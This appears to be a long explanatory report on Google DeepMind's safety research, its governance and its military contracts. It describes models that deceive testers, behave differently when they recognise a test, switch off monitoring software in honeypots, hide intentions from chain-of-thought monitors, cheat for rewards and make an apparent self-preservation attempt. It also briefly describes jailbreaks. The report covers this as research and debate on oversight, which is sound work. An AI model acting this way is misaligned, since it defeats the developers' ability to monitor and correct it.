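Here b is a constant, each d is one of the parts, and each a is the amount of that part in the mixture. Training pushes nearly all the a's to zero for any given text, so only a few parts are in use at once. Researchers hoped that each part would match a concept a person could name, such as sarcasm or legal language, and that they could then see which concepts the model was using.

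It is hard to know whether this succeeds, because nobody has a list of the model's real concepts to check against. In spring 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried a practical test. They reasoned that if the tool worked, it should help with a task people already cared about, and do it about as well as existing methods.

The task was to detect users who want help with something harmful, even when they disguise the request. The existing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. The team thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar requests. A probe that can use every number may learn coincidental patterns in its training examples, and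 a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts has fewer such patterns to learn.

The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models, and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, text meant to stop the model from refusing, for example by asking it to play a villain. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a question about weapons. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections. These included two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless prompts look dangerous that were not in the training prompts.

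The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single part of the autoencoder could not sort the training examples. With about 20 parts it could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have the advantage. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activations also did significantly worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing information about harmful intent.

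Smith and colleagues trained the tool further on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap. The tool also helped them notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have exploited. They cleaned up the data before the comparison, and they point out that this gave a slight advantage to the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned those differences.

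The researchers could not say why the autoencoder did worse than the probe. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was detecting a mixture of many concepts. Or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to find.

One disappointing result would not have changed the team's direction, but other researchers were having similar trouble. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that autoencoders occasionally beat simple methods on individual datasets, but that combining the two was not consistently better than using simple methods alone. Autoencoders had also done badly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations, though the evidence on this has since become more mixed. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), they came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark, but they needed a supervised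 procedure to choose and label their parts. Part of their original attraction was that they found concepts without labels.

### What the team changed

Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they had put a lot of their own effort into the technique. They wrote that it was unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon "and plausibly never will be", and they suspected that the field had over-invested in it.

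Nanda co-wrote that post, which also gives the team's view of how far interpretability can go. The team doubts that current autoencoders come close to a model's true concepts, and is unsure that such concepts exist. But it doesn't think anyone needs a perfect account of a model. A rough understanding might be enough to tell whether the model is pretending to share its developers' aims, just as a doctor can diagnose a heart attack without knowing what every cell is doing.

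In July 2026 Shah and his colleague Seb Farquhar described the safety team's previous two years of work (Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The interpretability researchers were still spending most of their effort on work other than autoencoders. They now started from a practical problem and measured their progress on a stand-in task. They had helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse. They also investigated the causes of suspicious behaviour, and traced one model's apparent attempt to preserve itself to ambiguous instructions. But they also released a new set of autoencoders for outside researchers to use on Google's Gemma 3 models.

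Probes can only detect things for which researchers already have labelled examples, which seriously limits their use against misalignment. Harmful requests are easy to collect because people write them. To train a probe for deception, researchers would need examples of a model that they knew was deceiving them and examples of one that they knew wasn't, but they want the probe because they can't reliably tell. Sparse autoencoders offered a possible way around this because they need no labels. Giving them up for probes was sensible, but it helped Google more with misuse than with misalignment.

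### Tests that a deceptive model could pass

Shah and Farquhar write that projects to develop tests of whether a model is aligned are usually "either important or tractable, but not both". They say tests that would still work on a model trying to deceive its testers would be hugely important, but developing them seems "very intractable".

One of the team's methods is the honeypot, a situation in which a model has an opportunity to sabotage something. For example, a coding agent might come across the settings for the software that monitors it. If it switches the software off for no good reason, its developers have useful evidence of possible sabotage. The team bases honeypots on situations that agents meet in real work, so that a model has less reason to suspect a test. Shah and Farquhar still guess that honeypots are "unlikely to catch very competent schemers", though they might catch early,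 clumsy ones.

The usual worry about models that recognise a test is that they will behave better during it, leading developers to underestimate the risk. Google DeepMind's researchers also found cases in which Gemini behaved worse, because it treated the test as one of strategic skill. A developer that took those results at face value would have overestimated the risk.

This affects Hassabis's main proposal, which is to test AI systems for deception. Three years after he told Time he wanted such tests, two of the people who lead that work at his laboratory have honeypots that might catch an incompetent deceiver, but no clear way to build a test that would catch a competent one.

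They are also unsure how people will supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most of the team's effort in this area goes into experiments with debate between copies of a model, which it hasn't published yet. Mowshowitz had wanted Google to test whether AI help really improves a person's judgement, and one of the team's published studies does this for fact-checking. Giving people evidence that the AI had found helped them a lot, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy.

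The theoretical work has a similar problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. The team's proposed remedy lets the opponent assign a probability to each claim. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is wrong, and it can't, because it has hidden the flaw too well.

### Why the written reasoning is useful

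The researchers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought because tools for examining its internals have been disappointing and tests are easy to fool. The chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a person or another AI system can read it as the model works.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. More than 40 researchers from competing laboratories signed the paper, according to Quartz. Legg and Dragan were among those from Google DeepMind. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak said Shah was one of the paper's three advisers. He also said the opportunity might disappear and that developers should try to preserve it.

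The objection is that a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the answer. In the same month, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead people and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. Yoshua Bengio signed both papers, which is consistent because monitoring written reasoning can be worthwhile even if it misses some things.

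Shah and Farquhar accept that models often give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning, but they say this tends to happen on easy tasks. Someone asked how they worked out six times seven may make up an explanation, but to multiply two eight-digit numbers with pencil and paper, they have to write out the actual working. The plans that would worry a safety researcher most, such as a long deception that has to survive inspection, are more like the eight-digit multiplication. The team tested this and reported that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the written reasoning to do the task.

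This argument shows only that the information must be somewhere in the text, not that people can understand it. So far they mostly can, because models learned to write from human writing, but training could change that. If a developer penalised a model every time it wrote down a suspicious plan, the model might learn to write innocent-looking text and carry out the plan anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, also warns that highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). The forum wants developers to publish standard measurements of how easily people can monitor their models.

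### OpenAI's Astra and the DeepMind Institute essay

A model could also stop needing to write down its reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a measure of how close a system is to this, called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

An ordinary Transformer passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers before it produces its next piece of text. With 60 layers, it can do roughly 60 steps, each depending on the last, before it has to write something. A longer calculation has to go through the text, where people can see it. A looped Transformer passes the numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so with ten loops the same model could do about 600 steps without showing them in the text.

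OpenAI used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra, the model it began to release in September 2026. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that Astra itself was harder to monitor. Other researchers did think Astra reasoned less in visible text, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. She also points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report this sort of change.

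On 16 September, the DeepMind Institute opened with Shah and Dragan's essay, *The case for reasoning transparency*. They wrote that new designs were making the most powerful models harder to monitor, but that this was not inevitable, and that developers and regulators should face the trade-off directly. They suggested that rules could either limit opaque serial depth or require developers to show that a less transparent system is still just as easy to monitor (Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*).

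The limit would be easier to enforce, since outsiders could check it from a description of the model's design. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly publish such information and have someone outside verify it. But a limit on depth would deal with only part of the problem. In November OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study of what makes written reasoning less useful to a monitor. They measured how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes there. Some design changes increased what a model could do without writing, as Shah and Dragan would expect, but so did being better at predicting text, which developers usually want from a new model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training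 on text written by other models could both make a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

The OpenAI researchers call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become "harder to monitor through their CoT" as developers scale them up. If they are right, a company could stay below a limit on depth and still lose the ability to monitor its models, though more slowly. Shah and Dragan's other rule covers this case, because it would require the developer to show that monitoring still worked, whatever the cause of the change. But it depends on good measurements, which don't exist yet.

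Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, reached a similar conclusion from its own testing. It reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Shah's team was arguing for readable reasoning more than a year before Astra appeared, though a sceptic could point out that a limit on hidden computation would be inconvenient for a rival that had just released a looped model. The team has also examined one of Google's own designs in the same way, publishing a study of how transparent DiffusionGemma is. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. Google may therefore have to give something up too if anyone adopts the rules.

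Shah and Farquhar wrote in July that it was important to prepare for losing the ability to monitor models' written reasoning, and that they would probably rely next on AI control. This means treating a model as though it might be hostile, restricting what it can do and checking its actions. Google already has monitors on some of the AI agents its staff use, and the team is still improving those monitors.

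### What the Institute can and can't say for Google

The Institute's directors wrote that they set it up because society needs "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" to reach a consensus about AGI. They expect its writers to disagree with one another and to change their minds (Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its first essays range well beyond safety. Stephen Cave, for example, draws on the disasters of the twentieth century to argue for a modest utopianism.

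The disclaimer that the essays are not Google's official view covers Shah and Dragan as well as Hassabis. It probably gave them more freedom, since a company statement proposing limits on the design of future models would have needed the approval of the people who design them. It also means that Google could release a looped Gemini without breaking any promise in the Institute's pages. The Italian site TecnoAndroid welcomed the Institute's willingness to publish ideas that conflict with Google's strategy, but wondered how many of them would lead to concrete decisions (TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind lancia il DeepMind Institute sull'AGI*).

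Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that companies shouldn't bind themselves to particular safety measures because researchers keep changing their minds about which ones work. He gave the example of training models on more writing about alignment, which people had liked two or three years earlier because the models could then help with the research. The prevailing view is now nearly the opposite, because such writing might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or tell it about the safeguards it would have to evade.

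That shows how unsettled the field is. It also suggests that in three years he might regret a fixed limit on opaque serial depth. A rule requiring developers to demonstrate monitorability would fit his views better, because they could still change their methods. He would also like outside evaluators to have enough access to judge a company's practices in detail, partly because they don't share its employees' biases.

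### How likely they think a catastrophe is

People in the field often ask each other for a "P(doom)", meaning the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The term has no agreed definition, so one person may mean extinction this century and another any future in which people permanently lose control. The statements below therefore don't all describe the same event.

| Date | Who | What they were estimating | What they said | Number? |
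|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis and Legg, as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement | Human extinction from AI | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | No |
| April 2025 | Hassabis, to Perrigo | Losing control of AI | Nobody knows enough to quantify it | No |
| April 2025 | Shah, Legg and colleagues | A model turning a wrong goal into an undesirable long-term one | "Very unlikely to plausible" | No, a range in words |
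| 2026 | Shah, to 80,000 Hours | Catastrophic misalignment | Plausible, but not what he expects by default | No |
| After he resigned | Turner, to Shapira | "P(doom)" | 25% | Yes |
| September 2026 | Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, in the Institute's launch essay | Loss of control of self-improving systems | A possible future concern | No |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, in Dublin | A serious security incident | Within about two years unless safety standards rise | A date, but no probability |

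Only Turner, who had resigned over Google's military contract, gave a figure for the risk of catastrophe. The others said, in effect, that the risk is above zero and worth a lot of effort. The April 2025 range covers only one step toward deceptive alignment, so it is not a probability of disaster.

More numbers might not help. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk, "to put it generously, nascent". There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught it to pass them. Turner's 25% is useful as the judgement of someone who knows the subject well, but it isn't measured the way an aircraft engine's failure rate is.

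### Are the executives more hopeful than the researchers?

Some of DeepMind's safety researchers are less hopeful than Shah, who told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. Many people worry that training will accidentally reward deception. Shah agrees that it easily could, but notes that developers train models on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month. He would expect a model trained this way to cheat for a good score at the end of the week. Seizing power would be useful only to a system with much longer-term and more ambitious goals, and he thinks short-term cheating might grow into such goals but probably won't.

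He doesn't base this optimism on the good behaviour of today's models, which he said "isn't really that much evidence" about the future. He originally worried that people would be unable to follow the arguments of superhuman systems, or to read reasoning that had become alien to them, but he said these problems had basically not arisen yet. He said this some months before the argument about Astra.

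The division between executives and researchers is also less clear than it sounds. Legg co-wrote both the April 2025 plan and the paper on monitoring chains of thought, so he knows what the researchers are worried about.

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis asked for enough time, among other things. The request makes sense if he believes that researchers could then deal with the technical risks, and Shah seems to believe something similar. But it's easy to drop the condition and say only that researchers can solve the problem, which is a much more comforting claim. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, was delighted with the essay's proposal that laboratories should give a standards body their models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but not to invent one that a deceptive model can't pass, which Shah and Farquhar consider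 close to intractable after years of work.

The researchers specify which of the tests Hassabis says the field needs they don't know how to make, but they are no more pessimistic than he is about whether things will turn out well. They also give some idea of how slowly the work goes. Almost two years passed between the safety team's last two general updates, and in that time the interpretability researchers gave up on their main line of work and started again with more modest aims. If the next update takes as long, it will come out only a few months before the earliest date in Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI.

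Besides doubting the arguments for disaster, Shah is hopeful mainly because he expects many of the problems to show up early enough for researchers to study them and test solutions. One of the best ways to notice such problems is to read a model's reasoning, but OpenAI's researchers and the AI Security Institute both found that reading it is getting harder.

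## The weapons pledge and the 2026 change of leadership

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that, in his words, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini for classified work. Most of the company's promises about AGI are too recent or too vague for anyone to tell whether they will last, but this one was specific and is now twelve years old.

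### From a ban to a judgement

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Hundreds of employees signed a letter against it and several resigned before managers backed down, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google then published AI principles with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

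In 2018, DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

Google still sold ordinary cloud services to armed forces. In May 2024 about 200 of the laboratory's staff, roughly 5% of the total, signed a letter urging it to drop its military contracts (GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024)).

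On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. The new version calls for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). It also cites global competition in AI as a reason for companies and governments to work together on national security.

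### Hassabis's defence

Two months later, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise for a chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He did not dispute that Google had made the promise or that it had lapsed.

He gave several reasons for the change. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. Working with governments also opened the way to regulated industries such as banking and health care. And he considered much of the technology a commodity, since anyone could now download fairly good AI models and use them for anything. For work made specially for governments, he said, Google would concentrate on fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

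The commodity argument is persuasive for routine work. If an army can summarise its maintenance reports with a free Chinese model, Google prevents nothing by refusing. The argument is less persuasive for the strongest models, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to negotiate for months over something it could download.

Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replies that Hassabis himself announced the removal of the bans, so the two statements can't both be true. Hassabis may be right that the general test survived, but the 2018 bans existed so that Google would not have to apply it to weapons contracts one at a time, while a large customer waited for an answer.

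### The agreement with the Department of War

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages about the contracts through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

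In January 2026 the department gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI signed a deal that it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

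Google's agreement became public in late April. The main account of its terms comes from one person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and Google's classified contract has not been released. Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* carried the details:

- The department may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.
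- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Google's statements support the outline. The company told The Information that the agreement amended its existing contract (Deccan Herald's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon*). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. A Google spokesperson said that providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security, and that the company still opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

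If the reported terms are accurate, Google can object to a use of Gemini but can't stop it. Google might also never learn of the use. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on its own sealed servers, and Google Cloud said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini on systems cut off from the internet, up to the Top Secret level.

This matters for misalignment as well as for weapons. Turner argues that on a classified network, nobody with the right training would check a model's chain of thought for deception unless the military learned how, as he hopes it will. A deceptive model would then be supervised least where it could reach powerful officials and their systems.

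### Turner's resignation

Turner left on 9 June 2026 and published his account in July. He had first objected to Google's cloud sales to American immigration agencies, after federal agents shot two people dead in January. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, he began trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms.

Turner thought Google could ignore a hundred unhappy engineers but not the loss of Dean, who co-led Gemini. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to intervene. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and the *New York Times* reported that signatures from Google staff made some officials warier of Google. Turner infers from the outcome that Dean never threatened to resign, but can't know this.

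Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-member review body that the chief scientist would appoint. The body could delay a contract for at most ten days, and executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all the company's AI employees would list each time executives did so. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Their staff liked it but said an answer would take months. The two senior people never gave him one, and Google signed before the end of April.

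Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his contract terms. But Google did not need the Pentagon's permission to set up the review body, so the lack of an answer on that part is harder to excuse. His account is detailed and he names people who could contradict it, but it is one side's version, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. Google also has an internal ethics review that can stop some work, and Turner credits it with ending a bid for a drone contract.

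Others left for similar reasons. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, titled his resignation letter "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass" (TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori and the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, and Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military use. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews all public sector contracts through a consistent process, including compliance with its AI principles, and protects employees who raise concerns (Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). This general answer does not address Kirsch's objection that Google can't see what the military does with its models.

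### How long the promise lasted

Suppose the army wants an AI system to schedule fuel deliveries, and another to suggest targets that an officer must approve before each strike. On a plain reading, the commitments would have treated these requests differently:

| Commitment | Who made it | Rules out the fuel schedule? | Rules out the suggested targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 sale condition | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Yes | Yes |
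| 2018 AI principles | Google, to the public | No | Probably |
| 2018 autonomous weapons pledge | DeepMind and individual signatories | No | Probably not, since an officer decides |
| 2025 AI principles | Google, to the public | No | Only if Google judges the harm too great |
| 2026 agreement, as reported | Google and the department | No | Not if the human oversight is "appropriate" |

Perrigo wrote that by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces, so the 2014 condition had been broken well before the classified agreement.

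It is less clear whether anyone has broken the 2018 pledge. Turner thinks its signatories support autonomous weapons if, after their company has given up its power to refuse, they keep improving an AI system for a military that wants such weapons. A signatory could answer that failing to prohibit something is different from helping to build it, and the Pentagon says it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. Since the work is classified, the signatories may never find out who is right. Turner asks them to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, to renounce it, or to resign. They would lose little by doing either of the first two.

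Google made the 2014 promise to the people who were selling it DeepMind. Those who stayed were best placed to complain about a breach, but they now worked for Google. Hassabis had tried to get a stronger safeguard by moving DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, which would not depend on anyone's good intentions, and had then decided to build "real trust" and be included in decisions when a safety issue came up. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

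Turner answers that an executive faces the same crisis with worse incentives, because he has shares in the company and friends who work there. He favours binding contracts, outside auditors and eventually legislation. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, calls the fate of the sale condition "a cautionary tale". It is particularly awkward for Hassabis, who was chief executive of the laboratory throughout and helped to write the new principles. He either could not hold Google to its promise or no longer wanted to, and his answers to Perrigo suggest that the latter was at least partly true by 2025.

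### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

On 5 August, Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, and Hassabis became its chair. Pichai told staff in a memo that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally", and that the two had long discussed a role that would let him focus fully on shaping the future of AGI (ITPro). Hassabis called this a pivotal moment in human history and wrote that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right" (9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026)). He also planned to spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs.

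Press reports put the change in a less flattering context. Google's flagship model was months late. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Dean announced on the same day that he was leaving to found a company with three colleagues. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%, Nolan reported. Several employees had also publicly resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A Google spokesperson said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

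Dean told the *New York Times* that, outside a public company, his team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Turner was glad Dean had left but noted that no public information links the departure to the military agreement.

### Who decides on releases now?

The people who build the models and many of those who turn them into products, including the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers, now report to Kavukcuoglu (Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*). Press accounts of the change don't specify who gives final approval to a release or whether Hassabis, as chair, can block one. Judging by the reporting lines, Kavukcuoglu makes the decision, and Pichai would settle any serious disagreement.

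Kavukcuoglu has said much less in public about safety than Hassabis. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in a short post thanking his boss that the company would "double down on our Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the products" it builds (Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026)). The post is weak evidence of his views on safety. His clearest statement is still the one about human oversight that he made to the *Financial Times* in November. He has not said publicly what test result would make him hold back a model.

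### More freedom or less power?

Hassabis has gained time from no longer running the company, but there is little sign that he can now say things he couldn't say earlier. The change could be read as freeing him to speak, since a chief executive who warns about a race has to explain his own release schedule. Since August he has helped to launch the DeepMind Institute and warned an audience in Dublin about a serious security incident. But he was still chief executive when he said in May that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, and when he proposed a standards body in July that could coordinate a slowdown.

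The other reading is that Hassabis lost the power to act on his warnings. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, doubts that he had much of it left, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. The 2023 merger gives this some support, since Hassabis, in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the board that oversaw research. The Pentagon agreement also suggests that Hassabis had little power, because Turner's proposal got no answer and the contract did not change, despite Hassabis's title.

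Still, Hassabis had more authority as chief executive. He could have ordered the laboratory to give outside testers a month with every new model, and Pichai would have had to overrule him to prevent it. As chair, he can recommend this, but Kavukcuoglu or Pichai has to agree.

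## What Google disclosed, and when: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2026 test intrusions

Google openly dropped its ban on weapons work in a blog post. It says it still keeps its promises to report on the safety of its models, but this is disputed. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. In September 2026 it confirmed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems four months earlier.

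### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to cover the company's safety tests, including tests for dangerous abilities as far as it could responsibly publish them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the United States had no such regulations in March 2025. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

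Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October, and again at a summit in Seoul the following year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from 21 May 2024, though some later press reports put the summit in February. Sixteen companies signed at first. Three of the eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, bear on this dispute:

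- Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" about this work, unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
- Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

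The Seoul commitments apply to more models than the White House ones, because they include models that match the best available without surpassing them. They define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", and they set no deadline for publishing anything. Paragraph VIII is easy to satisfy, since a company that had used no outside testers could comply by saying so, though not by refusing to answer.

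### Twenty-two days without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, noted that the announcement didn't mention safety. The newsletter called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory because, without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

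Google said it had tested the model before release. On 2 April, the day its researchers published their plan for AGI safety, a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

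Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. The card has seven numbered pages, one of them almost entirely a table of benchmark scores. It describes the training data and hardware and lists the kinds of safety test that Google carried out. These include tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but the card gives no results for them. Google wrote that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

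The card's only safety figures are five changes relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For text, the rate at which the model broke Google's safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 4% to 0.4%, a tenfold improvement, or from 40% to 36.4%, which would hardly matter. The main safety limitations listed are that the model refuses some harmless requests and can sound "preachy". These are relevant to users, but they give an official worried about biological weapons no useful information.

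Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had started holding back the results until it released a model to all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The card gives some support to the second explanation, since it says that a range of tests took place before release, though not that all of them did. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish one fuller report for each family of models. Bankston pointed out that versions adapted for special purposes, such as coding, can behave very differently from the original, so a single report per family might miss their risks.

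On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google updated the card to a 17-page document with results from specific tests. TIME reported that these showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's danger thresholds for acting autonomously or for the kind of reasoning needed to deceive its developers, according to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue hosted by MIT.

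The results were fairly reassuring, so it is hard to argue that Google was hiding something alarming. But users had the model for a month before they could see the results, and that would have been true even if the results had been bad.

### Does an experimental release count as deployment?

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who is in charge of Gemini as a product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. She said the company released such versions in a limited way to gather feedback and improve them, and would publish the card when it launched the finished product. Gülen (2025) describes this as a general policy in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* and notes that Google's rivals do not wait in this way.

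The policy has some merit because a staged release, like the private trial that DeepMind once considered for Sparrow, can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. An experimental model may also change every few weeks, so a card written for one version could mislead users of the next. Neither set of commitments has a deadline, so Google could argue that a report at the final launch would fulfill both.

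But the release was not limited in any ordinary sense. Before Doshi spoke, Google had already opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and announced that it wanted to get it into more hands "asap". In April 2025 anyone, including a criminal, could use Gemini by signing in. Most people would have considered a trial with a few thousand invited testers an experiment, and Google could have monitored them closely.

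The argument about changing versions is also weaker than it sounds. The 16 April card, for the "preview" version, uses benchmark scores from the experimental model of 25 March. If the two versions were similar enough to share benchmark scores, they were similar enough to share safety results. Doshi had also said that the safety tests were done, so Google only had to write up the results and warn that the model might change.

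The most serious problem is that Google decides when a model stops being labeled experimental. If a report is due only then, a company can postpone it indefinitely by keeping the label. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME to imagine a car maker that asked the public to report back when the brakes failed.

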